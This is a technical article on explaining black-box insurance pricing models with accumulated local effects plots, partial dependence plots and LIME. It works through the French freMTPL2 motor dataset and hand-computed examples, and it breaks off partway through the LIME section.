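# ALE plots, LIME and SHAP as explanations of insurance tariff models

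## Insurance tariffs, black-box models and the questions put to them

An insurance tariff is a rule for setting a policy's price from what the insurer knows about it, such as the driver's age, the brand of the car and the region. For decades actuaries have built such rules from generalized linear models (GLMs), which can be written out in full as a table of coefficients. Boosted trees and neural networks often predict claims better, but nobody can work out a price by reading their thousands of parameters.

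Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots, LIME and SHAP describe such a model after training. An ALE plot shows the average effect of one input on the prediction. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the predictions around one policy. SHAP divides one prediction among the inputs using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing a joint gain. All three are called post-hoc explanations because they query the trained model on chosen inputs without changing it.

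### How a tariff is built

A tariff model uses a policy's characteristics, which actuaries call rating factors, to predict what the policy will cost in claims. The prediction sets the technical price. Wüthrich (2026), in *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation*, calls this price the pure risk premium. It covers the expected claims, with no margin for expenses, capital or profit.

Most insurers do not model this cost in one piece. Deprez, Verbeke and Verdonck (2026), in *Is TabPFN the Silver Bullet for Insurance Pricing?*, write the technical price π as

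$$\pi = E\left(\frac{L}{e}\right) = E\left(\frac{N}{e}\right)\times E\left(\frac{L}{N}\,\Big|\,N>0\right)$$

where L is the total cost of the policy's claims, N is their number and e is the exposure, the part of a year for which the policy was in force. E(N/e) is the claim frequency. The other term on the right is the claim severity, the average cost of a claim. Multiplying the two gives the right answer if, among policies with the same rating factors, the number of claims has nothing to do with their average size, and actuaries usually assume so. The most common pairing, according to Israni, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models*, is a Poisson distribution for the number of claims and a gamma distribution for their size.

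Most published case studies use freMTPL2, a public French dataset of 678,013 motor third-party liability policies. It records nine rating factors:

- the driver's age and bonus-malus level
- the car's age, power, brand and fuel
- the region, the population density of the place where the driver lives, and an area code that grades places from rural to urban

The bonus-malus level summarises the driver's claims history. In France a new driver starts at 100. Each claim-free year lowers the level by 5%, to a minimum of 50, and at-fault claims raise it.

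Half the policies in freMTPL2 were in force for less than six months, so exposure matters. A modeller can add the log of exposure, log e, to the formula with a fixed coefficient of 1 (an offset), which makes the expected number of claims proportional to time. Modelling the annual claim rate N/e with e as a weight gives the same estimates. Leaving exposure out changes them. With each policy's annual rate capped at 15 claims, the plain average of the rates in freMTPL2 is 16.2%, while the average weighted by exposure is about 9.8%. A policy that ran for one month and had one claim has an annual rate of 12, and without weights it counts as much as a policy that ran for a full year without a claim. Wüthrich points out that an accident often ends the contract because the owner replaces the car, so short exposure and claims may also be related.

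### The GLM and its relativities

The classical tariff is a GLM with a log link. It sets the logarithm of the expected rate μ equal to a weighted sum of the rating factors:

$$\log \mu(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p$$

Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, μ(x) = exp(β₀) × exp(β₁x₁) × … × exp(βₚxₚ). For a factor with levels, such as brand, exp(β) is the relativity, the number by which a level multiplies the price relative to a base level.

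The table shows how a Poisson GLM for claim frequency, fitted to freMTPL2, prices one policy. The GLM uses all nine factors except the bonus-malus level and the area code. The driver is 45, the car is five years old with power class 6, and the population density is 250 people per square kilometre. The base levels are region R24, brand B12 and diesel.

| Factor | Value | Added on the log scale | Multiplies the rate by |
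|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | – | −2.114 | 0.121 |
| Vehicle age | 5 | −0.172 | 0.842 |
| Driver age | 45 | −0.230 | 0.795 |
| Log of density | 5.52 | +0.356 | 1.428 |
| Vehicle power | 6 | +0.029 | 1.030 |
| Region | R11 (Paris region) | −0.087 | 0.916 |
| Brand | B1 | −0.160 | 0.852 |
| Fuel | petrol | +0.067 | 1.069 |
| Total | | −2.311 | 0.099 |

The expected frequency is 0.099 claims a year. If a severity model predicts €1,500 per claim for the same policy, the technical price is about €149 for a full year and €74 for six months.

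Anyone can check this premium with a pocket calculator and see what would change it. Insuring a B12 car instead of a B1 car would cost 17% more, for this driver and for every other driver in the portfolio. The table also shows a weakness of the model, which has only one coefficient for driver age. Each extra year therefore lowers the rate by 0.5%, at 20 just as at 80, although claim frequency is far higher for the youngest drivers and typically rises again in old age. An actuary can correct this by cutting age into bands or fitting a curve, and can add a term for a particular combination of brand and vehicle age, but has to think of each correction first.

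### What boosted trees and neural networks gain

A decision tree splits policies by yes-or-no questions about their rating factors and gives each final group, or leaf, one number. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to what the earlier ones left unexplained. With a log link the sum has the form

$$\log \mu(x) = F_0 + \nu \sum_{m=1}^{M} h_m(x)$$

where each h is a tree and ν is a small number that damps its contribution. Nobody has to specify a curve for driver age, because many splits at different ages approximate any shape. Nor does anybody have to specify interactions. A tree that splits on vehicle age and then, only among new cars, on brand already contains one. Neural networks reach a similar flexibility by passing weighted sums of the inputs through nonlinear functions, layer after layer.

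On freMTPL2 the gain is clear. The usual yardstick is the Poisson deviance, a measure of misfit for counts. For an observed rate y and a prediction ŷ it equals

$$S(\hat y, y) = 2\left[\,y\log\frac{y}{\hat y} - (y-\hat y)\right]$$

with the log term set to zero when y is zero. The share of deviance explained is the percentage by which a model's exposure-weighted average deviance falls below that of a constant prediction. On policies held back from training, the seven-factor GLM above explains 0.98% and a boosted-trees model with the same seven factors explains 5.0%. The GLM consists of 14 coefficients. The boosted model consists of 361 trees with up to 31 leaves each, so it can hold more than 11,000 leaf values, and no single one of them means anything to an underwriter.

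Both percentages depend on how the data are split. Many rows of freMTPL2 have identical rating factors and almost identical policy numbers, and are probably the same policy entered several times; the largest such group has 22 rows. A grouped split keeps all rows of a group together in either the training or the test data. A purely random split puts copies of some training policies in the test data, which rewards memorisation and raises the GLM's figure to 1.09% and that of the boosted trees to 6.0%.

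The gap of four percentage points overstates how far a good GLM falls behind, though. The GLM here omits the bonus-malus level, a strong predictor, and gives every numeric variable a linear effect. *Tab-TRM* (2026), which introduces a small recursive neural network for pricing, compares test losses on a cleaned version of freMTPL2. These work out at 5.3% of deviance explained for a carefully engineered GLM with 50 parameters, 5.9% for a generalized additive model (a GLM that allows curved effects) and 7.3% for the best network. The data and the split differ from those behind the 0.98%, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a GLM can clearly achieve most of the gain over a constant price.

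The gain is also not automatic. Deprez and colleagues ran the boosting program XGBoost on freMTPL2 frequencies with settings from earlier research and no tuning, and its deviance (0.344) was worse than the GLM's (0.296). Israni and colleagues support machine learning more firmly. Across two motor datasets, the GLM did significantly worse on most of their pricing and fairness measures, although no single alternative was best on all of them.

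Single-digit percentages look poor to anyone used to other prediction problems. Claims are rare, however, and mostly a matter of luck. *Gini Score under Ties and Case Weights* (2025) counts 23,738 claims in 322,392 policy-years of the cleaned training data, a frequency of 7.36%, and no policy with more than five. (The cleaned version contains fewer claims than the one behind the 9.8% above.)

Even a perfect tariff may explain only a small share of the deviance. Suppose that 75 of every 100 policies have a true rate of 8 claims per 100 years, that the other 25 have a rate of 16, and that the insurer knows which is which. Charging everyone for the average rate of 10 gives an expected deviance of 0.476 per policy-year, while charging each policy for its true rate gives 0.465. The perfect tariff therefore explains 2.3% of the deviance, and the rest is chance that no model can remove. A reduction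 in deviance of around 1% may still be financially substantial across a large portfolio, according to *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026).

So an insurer gives up the table of coefficients for a real gain whose size depends on how good its GLM was. Unless it chooses a model that is transparent by construction, it has to work out from the model's predictions alone what the table showed.

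### Effects, curves and the log scale

The part of a model's output that depends on one rating factor alone is that factor's main effect. An interaction is the part that arises because the effect of one factor depends on the value of another. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, make this exact for a pair of factors. Set them to values a and b for every policy, leave everything else as it is, and average the predictions. The result is a surface F(a, b), and the pair has no interaction when

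$$F(a,b) = c + \alpha(a) + \beta(b)$$

In their small example, raising one factor from 0 to 1 adds 20 to the prediction, whatever the value of the other. When they change one cell of the table from 90 to 130, the same step adds 60 in that row and 20 elsewhere, so no choice of α and β can reproduce the table. In their analysis of the French data, the strongest interaction is between vehicle age and vehicle brand.

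Whether a tariff has interactions depends on the scale. If a bad claims history doubles the rate in a GLM, it adds 5 points for a driver whose rate would otherwise be 5% and 20 points for one at 20%, so on the scale of rates the claims history seems to interact with everything else in the tariff. On the log scale it adds log 2, or 0.69, for both. Actuaries therefore usually read tariff models on the log scale, f(x) = log μ(x), where a purely multiplicative tariff is a sum and anything left over is an interaction. Explanations of the frequency and severity models can also be added on this scale, because the logarithm of the technical price is the log frequency plus the log severity.

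The most direct way to see what a model does with one factor is to vary that factor for one policy and hold the rest fixed. Statisticians call the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. For policy i and factor j it is

$$\text{ICE}_{i,j}(v) = f(v,\, x_{i,\setminus j})$$

where the last symbol stands for the policy's other factors. The 45-year-old's ICE curve for driver age, for instance, shows the log rate the model would predict if that person were 18, 19 and so on, with the same car in the same place. For the GLM these curves are parallel straight lines. For boosted trees they bend and cross, and when curves are not parallel the factor interacts with something, though the plot does not reveal with what.

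Averaging the ICE curves over the portfolio gives the partial dependence (PD) plot:

$$\text{PD}_j(v) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(v,\, x_{i,\setminus j})}{\sum_i w_i}$$

with the exposures as weights w. For the GLM, the PD plot of driver age is a line whose slope is the coefficient, −0.0051. For a black box it is the nearest equivalent to a column of relativities: the exponential of the difference between two points on the curve says by how much, on average, the model's rate changes when everyone moves from one value to the other. An average can hide a lot. If a factor raises the price for half the portfolio and lowers it by the same proportion for the other half, its PD plot is flat.

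### What people want to know

An ICE curve is a local explanation because it concerns one policy, and a PD plot is a global one because it describes the model across a portfolio. Which kind is useful depends on who is asking. An actuary reviewing a new model wants to know how the price moves with one factor, for example whether it falls smoothly with driver age or jumps at 26 for no good reason. PD and ALE plots address this question. A policyholder wants to know why their policy costs what it does, which LIME and SHAP address. The team deciding what goes into next year's tariff wants to know which factors matter and which pairs interact. Nine factors make 36 pairs, too many to examine one by one, so the team needs rankings.

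The rating factors depend on one another, partly by design, which makes all three questions much harder to answer. The rules tie a driver's bonus-malus level to age, because an 18-year-old has had no time to earn a discount. Density and the area code measure nearly the same thing, and the Paris region is dense almost everywhere. When two factors move together, estimating the effect of one with the others held fixed can involve policies that hardly exist.

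### A toy portfolio with two correlated factors

A portfolio of 100 policies with equal exposure illustrates the difficulty. Let A = 1 for a young driver and B = 1 for a high bonus-malus level.

| | B = 0 | B = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 70 | 5 | 75 |
| A = 1 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The correlation between A and B is 0.73. Suppose the insurer uses a tariff that depends only on B. It predicts 8 claims per 100 years when B = 0 and 16 when B = 1, the rates from the deviance calculation above. Because we know the whole formula, we can check any explanation of the tariff against it.

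Young drivers nevertheless pay more, because 20 of the 25 have a high bonus-malus level. Their average rate is 14.4 per 100 years, against 8.5 for everyone else. A chart of average prices by age group would show a 69% surcharge for young drivers, although the tariff contains none. The PD plot for A is correctly flat, because setting A to 0 or 1 for all policies changes no prediction. The curve lies at a rate of 9.5 rather than the portfolio mean of 10, because averaging on the log scale and converting back gives a geometric mean. For B the PD plot rises by log 2, which corresponds to the correct relativity of 2.

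The PD plot reaches this result by extrapolation, which is risky because it queries the model on combinations that the training data hardly contain. To compute the value at B = 1, the procedure assigns a high bonus-malus level to all 100 policies. This puts 75 of them in the cell A = 0, B = 1, where the portfolio has only five. The extrapolation does no harm here because the formula is the same everywhere. A boosted-trees model has no such formula, and its prediction in a cell with so few policies can be almost anything. If it set the rate in that cell at 32 instead of 16 and agreed with the B-only tariff everywhere else, the PD plot would show a relativity of 3.4 for B instead of 2, although the price would have changed for only five of the 100 policies.

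The same thing happens on a larger scale with freMTPL2. Computing the PD plot at bonus-malus level 50 means assigning that level to every 18-year-old in the data, although under the French rules it takes about thirteen claim-free years to reach.

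## Accumulated local effects: the average effect of one rating factor

One way to avoid the extrapolation in PD plots is to average only over the policies that have a given value of the factor. This gives a marginal plot, or M plot:

$$M_j(v) = \frac{1}{n(v)}\sum_{i:\,x_{i,j}\approx v} f(x_i)$$

where n(v) is the number of policies whose value of factor j is close to v. An M plot needs no invented policies, because it averages the predictions for the portfolio as it stands.

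The M plot has a different fault, which the toy portfolio with the B-only tariff shows. A high bonus-malus level adds log 2 to the log rate, and 20 of the 25 young drivers and 5 of the 75 older drivers have one. The average log rates are therefore log 8 + 0.8 log 2 for young drivers and log 8 + 0.067 log 2 for older drivers. The difference is 0.733 log 2, so the M plot gives young drivers a relativity of 1.66 instead of the correct 1. (The 69% surcharge found earlier is the same comparison made with rates instead of logarithms.) The plot attributes the effect of the bonus-malus level to age, as a regression of claims on age alone would. Statisticians call this omitted variable bias.

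Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed ALE plots to avoid both faults.

### How to compute an ALE curve

Like an M plot, an ALE plot uses the policies near a value, but it averages changes in their predictions instead of the predictions themselves. For drivers aged about 30, one computes each driver's log rate at 29 and at 31, with the same car, region and bonus-malus level, and subtracts the first from the second. The effect of the bonus-malus level is in both predictions, so it cancels unless it changes with age. Adding up the average changes from the youngest age upwards gives a curve over the whole age range.

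For a model with smooth predictions, the definition is

$$\text{ALE}_j(v) = \int_{z_{\min}}^{v} E\left[\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(X_j, X_{\setminus j})\,\Big|\,X_j=z\right]dz - c$$

The expectation runs over policies whose factor j equals z, and the constant c gives the curve an average of zero over the portfolio. Boosted trees have no useful derivative, since their predictions are flat between splits and jump at them. The estimator therefore works with differences across bins:

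1. Cut the range of the factor into K bins at its quantiles, so that each bin holds about the same number of policies. The lowest edge z₀ lies just below the smallest value.
2. For each policy in bin k, predict once with the factor at the bin's lower edge and once with it at the upper edge. Subtract the first prediction from the second.
3. Average these differences over the policies in the bin.
4. Add up the averages from the first bin to the one that contains v.
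5. Subtract the portfolio average of the resulting curve.

Steps 2 to 4 give the uncentred curve

$$\hat g_j(v) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(v)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i\in \text{bin } k}\left[f(z_k, x_{i,\setminus j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x_{i,\setminus j})\right]$$

where n_k is the number of policies in bin k and k(v) is the bin that contains v. An actuary can weight the averages by exposure, as in a PD plot.

Six policies are enough to do this by hand. Drivers aged 19, 32 and 38 have bonus-malus level 100, and drivers aged 45, 60 and 75 have level 50. Three bins of two policies each have their edges at 18, 32, 45 and 75. Suppose a boosted-trees model predicts these claims per 100 years:

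| Bonus-malus level | Age 18 | Age 32 | Age 45 | Age 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 15 |
| 50 | 40 | 8 | 7.2 | 9 |

The rate of 40 is an accident of the tree splits. No 18-year-old can have level 50, so no data corrected it.

| Bin | Drivers in it | Change in log rate across the bin | Average | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–32 | 19 and 32 | log(16/24) = −0.405 for both | −0.405 | −0.405 |
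| 32–45 | 38 and 45 | log(12/16) = −0.288 and log(7.2/8) = −0.105 | −0.197 | −0.602 |
| 45–75 | 60 and 75 | log(9/7.2) = 0.223 for both | 0.223 | −0.379 |

The running total averages −0.462 over the six policies. Subtracting this average gives ALE values of 0.462 at age 18, 0.057 at 32, −0.140 at 45 and 0.083 at 75. The relativity of an 18-year-old to a 45-year-old is exp(0.602), or 1.83.

The PD plot gives 3.33 for the same comparison, because it sets all six drivers' ages to 18, including the three with level 50, and therefore uses the rate of 40. The ALE calculation does not use the accidental cell, since nobody in the youngest bin has level 50. From age 32 upwards the two curves have the same shape.

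In the toy portfolio, ALE and PD both give the correct relativities of 1 for age and 2 for the bonus-malus level. ALE would not help much, though, if the model predicted the wrong rate in the sparse cell. A factor with two levels has only one step, which spans its whole range. If all policies enter the average for that step, ALE and PD are the same calculation, and with the rate of 32 in the sparse cell both give the misleading relativity of 3.4. ALE avoids extrapolation only where a factor has enough intermediate values to keep the steps short.

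### Additive recovery, pairs of factors and cost

If the log rate is a sum of separate effects, one per factor, then the change across a bin is f_j(z_k) − f_j(z_{k−1}) for every policy in it, and the changes add up to f_j, apart from a constant. Apley and Zhu call this property additive recovery. It holds however strongly the factors depend on one another. PD plots also have this property, but M plots do not. For the GLM in the previous section, the ALE curve of driver age is a straight line with slope −0.0051, equal to the model's coefficient for driver age.

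One reason to plot ALE curves on the log scale is that a multiplicative tariff becomes additive there, and ALE recovers each factor's effect in an additive model up to a constant, even when the factors are dependent. On the scale of rates, the tariff is a product, and ALE recovers the shape of a factor's effect only if that factor is independent of the others. A partial dependence (PD) plot recovers that shape even when the factors are dependent.

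For a pair of factors j and l, the method uses a grid of cells. For each policy in a cell with edges z_{k−1}, z_k and s_{m−1}, s_m, it computes a difference of differences:

$$\Delta_i = \left[f(z_k,s_m,\cdot) - f(z_{k-1},s_m,\cdot)\right] - \left[f(z_k,s_{m-1},\cdot) - f(z_{k-1},s_{m-1},\cdot)\right]$$

where the dot stands for the policy's remaining factors. Averaging Δ within cells and adding up across the grid gives a surface. Subtracting the surface's own two ALE main effects and its mean leaves the second-order ALE effect, which contains only the interaction. In the table of six drivers, the log rate changes by −0.288 between ages 32 and 45 at level 100 but by −0.105 at level 50, so Δ is −0.182. In a purely multiplicative tariff it is zero in every cell.

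When factors are correlated, many cells are empty, such as the one for teenagers at level 50. Apley and Zhu fill each empty cell with a weighted average of the nearest occupied ones. They prove that the way cells outside the convex hull of the data (the smallest convex region that contains all the points) are filled does not affect the surface inside the hull. They also recommend marking empty cells on the plot.

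An ALE curve for one factor takes 2n model evaluations for n policies, whatever the number of bins, while a PD plot at K values takes Kn. For a pair of factors, ALE takes 4n evaluations and a PD plot takes K²n. With K = 50, a PD plot therefore needs 25 times as many evaluations as ALE for one factor and 625 times as many for two. On all of freMTPL2, one factor takes 1.4 million evaluations with ALE and 34 million with a PD plot.

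ALE's advantage in computation matters less in practice, because a PD plot does not need the whole portfolio. In their lecture notes *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications*, Lorentzen and Mayer average only 1,000 ICE curves for each PD plot, so a plot with 50 values takes 50,000 model evaluations. An ALE curve with 50 bins would use 20 of those 1,000 policies per bin.

### Tests against PD plots

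Apley and Zhu first tested ALE on an example with known effects. They drew 200 points close to the line x₂ = x₁, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.05 on each coordinate, and set Y = X₁ + X₂² exactly. They then fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, roughly the best size by cross-validation. The correct effects are a straight line for X₁ and a parabola for X₂, and the ALE curves came close to both. The PD curve for X₁ was much too high at small values because the tree happened to make high predictions for small x₁ and large x₂, a combination absent from the training data. The M plots for X₁ and X₂ were nearly identical because each mixed the two effects.

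For a second test they added noise of standard deviation 0.1 to Y, fitted a neural network with ten hidden nodes, and repeated this on 50 fresh datasets. The ALE curves were close to the correct ones every time, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks still predicted about as well as possible, with cross-validated R² between 0.965 and 0.975 against a best achievable value of about 0.972. A tariff model can therefore predict as well as the data allow and still have a misleading PD plot.

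Both tests favour ALE in one respect, because the true function is a sum, and additive recovery guarantees that ALE gives the right answer for sums when the model is well fitted.

Apley and Zhu's real-data example is a neural network that predicts hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. It was fitted to 17,393 hours of data with 11 inputs, several of them closely related. The example has interactions, and the true effects are unknown. For "feeling temperature", which adjusts for humidity and wind, the ALE curve rises to about 26°C and then falls, while the PD curve for the same network keeps rising even beyond 40°C. Apley and Zhu prefer the ALE curve because few people want to cycle in such heat. This argument is sensible, but it doesn't show which curve better describes the network, because it relies on how cyclists behave. Extrapolation is a likely cause of the disagreement, but interactions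 can also make the two curves differ, even when the model is accurate everywhere.

### When correlated factors interact

The simplest case is f = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with correlation ρ. The slope of f in x₁ is x₂, and among cases with x₁ = z the average of x₂ is ρz. Accumulating this slope and centring the result gives

$$\text{ALE}_1(x_1) = \tfrac12\rho\,(x_1^2-1), \qquad \text{PD}_1(x_1)=0$$

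With ρ = 0.8, the ALE curve is a parabola that equals −0.4 at x₁ = 0 and 1.2 at x₁ = ±2. With ρ = −0.8 the parabola is upside down, and with ρ = 0 the curve is flat. All three cases use the same formula for f and differ only in the portfolio.

Both plots can mislead. Increasing x₁ from 0 to 2 raises the prediction by 3.2 for a case with x₂ = 1.6 and lowers it by 3.2 for a case with x₂ = −1.6. The PD plot averages these opposite changes over all cases and shows no effect, although x₁ matters for almost every case. The ALE curve rises at high x₁ because most cases there also have a high x₂, so a further increase in x₁ raises their prediction. But the ALE curve is a parabola, while every ICE curve is a straight line, so it doesn't describe the effect for any single case. Apley and Zhu themselves conclude that nobody should read main effects alone when interactions are strong.

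Grömping (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, worked through a less extreme case:

$$f = 200 + x_1 - 0.5x_2 + 0.1x_1x_2$$

The inputs are normal, with means 10 and 50 and standard deviations 2 and 5. The PD plot of x₂ is a line with slope 0.5 at any correlation. The ALE curve, apart from a constant, depends on it:

| Correlation | ALE curve of x₂ | Slope at 40 | Slope at 60 |
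|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2.3x₂ − 0.018x₂² | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 0.5x₂ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | −1.3x₂ + 0.018x₂² | 0.14 | 0.86 |

All three curves rise by 10 between 40 and 60, so they differ only in shape. Extrapolation does not cause this difference, because the formula is correct everywhere. The GLM lacks an interaction term, since the effect of x₂ is a straight line at every value of x₁. However, an actuary who saw the flattening curve for a correlation of −0.9 might replace a linear term with a spline instead of adding the interaction.

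### Reading the curve over its whole range

Apley and Zhu warn against reading an ALE curve, even for an additive model, as the effect of changing one factor while everything else stays the same. For driver age, this would mean following one driver across all ages with the other rating factors fixed. Holding the bonus-malus level at 50 and moving age from 75 down to 18 leads far outside the data, where nobody knows the claim rate and the model's prediction is unreliable.

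In the example with six drivers, the curve's step from age 18 to 32 comes from drivers with level 100, the step from 45 to 75 comes from drivers with level 50, and the middle step mixes the two. The relativity of 1.83 between ages 18 and 45 therefore applies to no driver. The model's own ratio is 24/12, or 2, at level 100 and 5.6 at level 50, where it depends on the accidental cell. Each stretch of the curve is reliable for the policies within it. For example, it shows how much the predicted rate falls per year of age among drivers in their twenties. Joining the stretches makes the pattern easier to see, but comparisons between distant ages depend on the assumption that effects add up on the log scale.

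### Bins, sampling error and confidence bands

Every ALE curve depends on the choice of bins. Wide bins smooth over sharp changes and bring back extrapolation, because a policy near one edge is also evaluated with the value at the other. Narrow bins contain few policies, so their averages are noisy, and the noise accumulates along the curve. Quantile bins spread the policies evenly but can differ greatly in width. Many drivers have the minimum bonus-malus level of 50 and few are above 100, so the top bin may cover a large range of levels. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* warns that skewed inputs like this one can produce odd-looking curves.

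*RHALE* (Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues, 2023) lets the bins vary in width. Its algorithm looks for bins within which the local effects are similar, and requires a minimum number of points in each, typically a twentieth of the data. In a test with 60 data points, on a function that is curved in one half of its range and flat in the other, five equal bins gave a biased curve and 50 gave a noisy one. The algorithm used six bins for the curved half and one for the flat half. It relies on the model's derivatives, which suits neural networks. But the derivative of a boosted-trees model is zero almost everywhere, so the method does not directly apply to the most common machine-learning tariffs.

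*Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (Heiß, Bögel and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data a curve needs. For a fixed model and equally filled bins, the sampling variance of an ALE curve is roughly proportional to K/n, where K is the number of bins and n is the number of policies. For a PD plot, it is roughly proportional to 1/n. The variance of the ALE curve and of the centred PD plot comes only from interactions, because without them a given change in the rating factor changes the prediction by the same amount for every policy.

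In one of their simulations, they deliberately overfitted XGBoost to samples of 1,250 rows and drew each curve at 100 points, so a validation set of 250 rows left two or three rows per bin. Using that set instead of the training data raised the variance of one ALE curve from 0.10 to 0.60, but raised the variance of the PD plot for the same input only from 0.23 to 0.24.

They recommend computing ALE curves on the training data, where they found no appreciable bias from overfitting, or averaging the curves from several cross-validation folds. They tested only two kinds of model and few inputs. In a large motor portfolio, the sampling problem mostly affects segments with few policies, since 100 bins on freMTPL2 would hold about 6,800 policies each.

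Confidence bands for ALE curves usually come from the bootstrap, which recomputes the curve on many samples drawn with replacement from the data. Okoli (2023), in *Statistical inference using machine learning and classical techniques*, points out that each sample has its own quantiles and hence its own bins, so the curves do not line up. Using the full dataset's bins for every sample solves this problem.

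Okoli's software can also refit the model on every bootstrap sample, an option intended for small datasets. Without refitting, the band shows how precisely the curve describes one fitted model, but not how much the model would change with other data. In a simulation by Heiß and colleagues with a well-tuned XGBoost model, about two thirds of the variance of one ALE curve came from refitting. For a portfolio of several hundred thousand policies, a band without refitting would be very narrow, and an actuary could learn little from it about whether next year's model will look the same.

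### Brands, regions and hidden differences

ALE adds up changes from one level of a factor to the next, so the levels need an order. Age and area code have one, but brands and regions do not. For these, Apley and Zhu put similar levels next to each other. They measure how much the distributions of the other factors differ between each pair of levels, then use multidimensional scaling to arrange the levels on a line so that the distances match these differences as closely as possible. Neighbouring brands then have similar drivers and cars, so switching a policy from one brand to the next involves little extrapolation.

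On the log scale, the order of a factor's levels makes no difference in a multiplicative tariff, but it does in a model with interactions. Suppose three brands P, Q and R have equally many policies. All of P's cars are old, half of Q's are new and all of R's are new. The model doubles the rate for new cars of brand R and gives all other cars the same rate. Each step averages over the policies of the two neighbouring brands. In the order P, Q, R, the step from P to Q is zero, and three quarters of the cars in the step from Q to R are new, so R's relativity to P is 2^0.75, or 1.68. In the order Q, P, R, half the cars in the last step are new, so the relativity is 2^0.5, or 1.41. An actuary who copies brand relativities from an ALE plot into a GLM should therefore know how the software ordered the brands. Such a case is plausible, because the strongest interaction in freMTPL2 is between vehicle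 age and brand.

Averaging can also hide an effect, as it does in PD plots. Gkolemis and colleagues give an example in which one input has a slope of −5 for half the cases and +5 for the other half, depending on the sign of another input. The ALE curve is flat, as it would be for an input the model ignores. To reveal such effects, they plot the standard deviation of the local effects around the curve, which is 5 in this example and zero for an ignored input. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, accumulate the individual changes along paths through the data, which produces a collection of curves instead of a single average.

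### Whether an actuary should use ALE

In *Responsible Machine Learning with Insurance Applications*, Lorentzen and Mayer describe ALE as an attempt to overcome the extrapolation of PD plots, but leave it out because it is "more difficult to calculate and to interpret". They use PD and ICE plots instead, and add an M plot of driver age on policies held back from training. The M plot shows that the boosted trees and a generalized additive model have almost the same average predictions at each age, while the GLM's predictions for young drivers are far too low. They also suggest comparing a factor's M plot with its PD plot to see how much of the difference between groups comes from the factor itself.

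The choice of PD plots is easier to defend for the seven-factor models of the previous section than for a full tariff. Those models leave out the bonus-malus level and the area code, which removes two of the strongest dependencies in the data, so a PD plot is likely to extrapolate less. A tariff that includes the bonus-malus level needs a check on how combinations such as level 50 with age 18 affect its PD plots.

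Comparing the ALE plot with a PD plot takes little extra work. The chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* reports that the two usually looked alike in its author's applications, even with correlated factors, and recommends reading the PD plot when they agree because its meaning is simpler. When they disagree, the cause may be extrapolation or an interaction between correlated factors. Grömping proposes a stratified PD plot that can help distinguish the two. For driver age, an insurer would split the portfolio by bonus-malus level and draw a separate PD curve for each group, covering only the ages that occur in it. If the curves are parallel on the log scale, extrapolation is the more likely cause. If they are not, the tariff contains an interaction that no single curve for driver age can represent.

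## LIME: a simple model fitted around one policy

Unlike ALE and PD curves, LIME explains the price of a single policy. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed fitting a simple model to the black box's predictions for altered versions of a single case. This can work because a boosted-trees model may be close to linear among similar policies even when it is too complicated to summarise in a few coefficients for a whole portfolio.

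### The algorithm and its default settings

Let x₀ be the policy to explain and f the tariff model's log rate. LIME then takes five steps:

1. Create N artificial policies by changing the rating factors of x₀ at random.
2. Predict the log rate of each artificial policy with the tariff model.
3. Give each artificial policy a weight that falls with its distance from x₀.
4. Select at most K factors and fit a weighted linear regression of the predictions on them.
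5. Read the coefficients as the effects of those factors near x₀.

In symbols, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\pi(z_i)\left[f(z_i)-g(z_i')\right]^2+\Omega(g), \qquad \pi(z)=\exp\left(-\frac{D(x_0,z)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here z is an artificial policy, z′ is a simplified description of it (for example, whether the driver is in the same age band as the policyholder), and D is a distance. The kernel width ν controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. The penalty Ω is zero for a model with at most K coefficients and infinite otherwise. Searching every set of K factors would take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues select K factors with the lasso, a regression that sets weak coefficients to zero, and then refit by least squares.

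The method leaves the user to decide how to alter a policy and what counts as near. In practice the software's defaults usually decide. A copy of the Python code, Hugging Face's *lime tabular*, and the documentation of the LIME package agree on them:

- The program creates 5,000 artificial policies.
- It cuts each numeric factor into four bins at the quartiles. The regression then contains only a yes-or-no variable for whether the artificial policy is in the same bin as the real one.
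- It draws every factor separately from its distribution in the whole portfolio. With the bins switched off, it draws numeric factors from a normal distribution around the portfolio mean, not around the policy.
- The kernel width is 0.75√d, where d is the number of factors.
- The regression is a ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients slightly, and it keeps up to ten factors. A tariff with nine factors therefore gets no shortening unless the user asks for it.

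*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives the kernel width as √(0.75d), which is 2.60 for nine factors, while the code gives 2.25.

### How local the fit is

An example with the bins switched off shows what these settings do. Let x be driver age, measured in standard deviations from the mean, and suppose the log rate is f(x) = x², so that the youngest and oldest drivers pay most. The artificial drivers' ages follow a standard normal distribution. Multiplying its density by the weights gives another normal distribution, with mean m and variance s²:

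$$m=\frac{x_0}{1+\nu^2}, \qquad s^2=\frac{\nu^2}{1+\nu^2}$$

This is a special case of a formula that *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) gives for any normal sampling distribution. The weighted regression slope is the covariance of x² and x divided by the variance of x, or 2ms²/s² = 2m. LIME's slope is therefore 2x₀/(1+ν²), while the correct slope at x₀ is 2x₀.

The table applies this to a driver 1.5 standard deviations younger than average. If the mean age is 45 and the standard deviation is 14 years, this driver is 24. The correct slope is −3.

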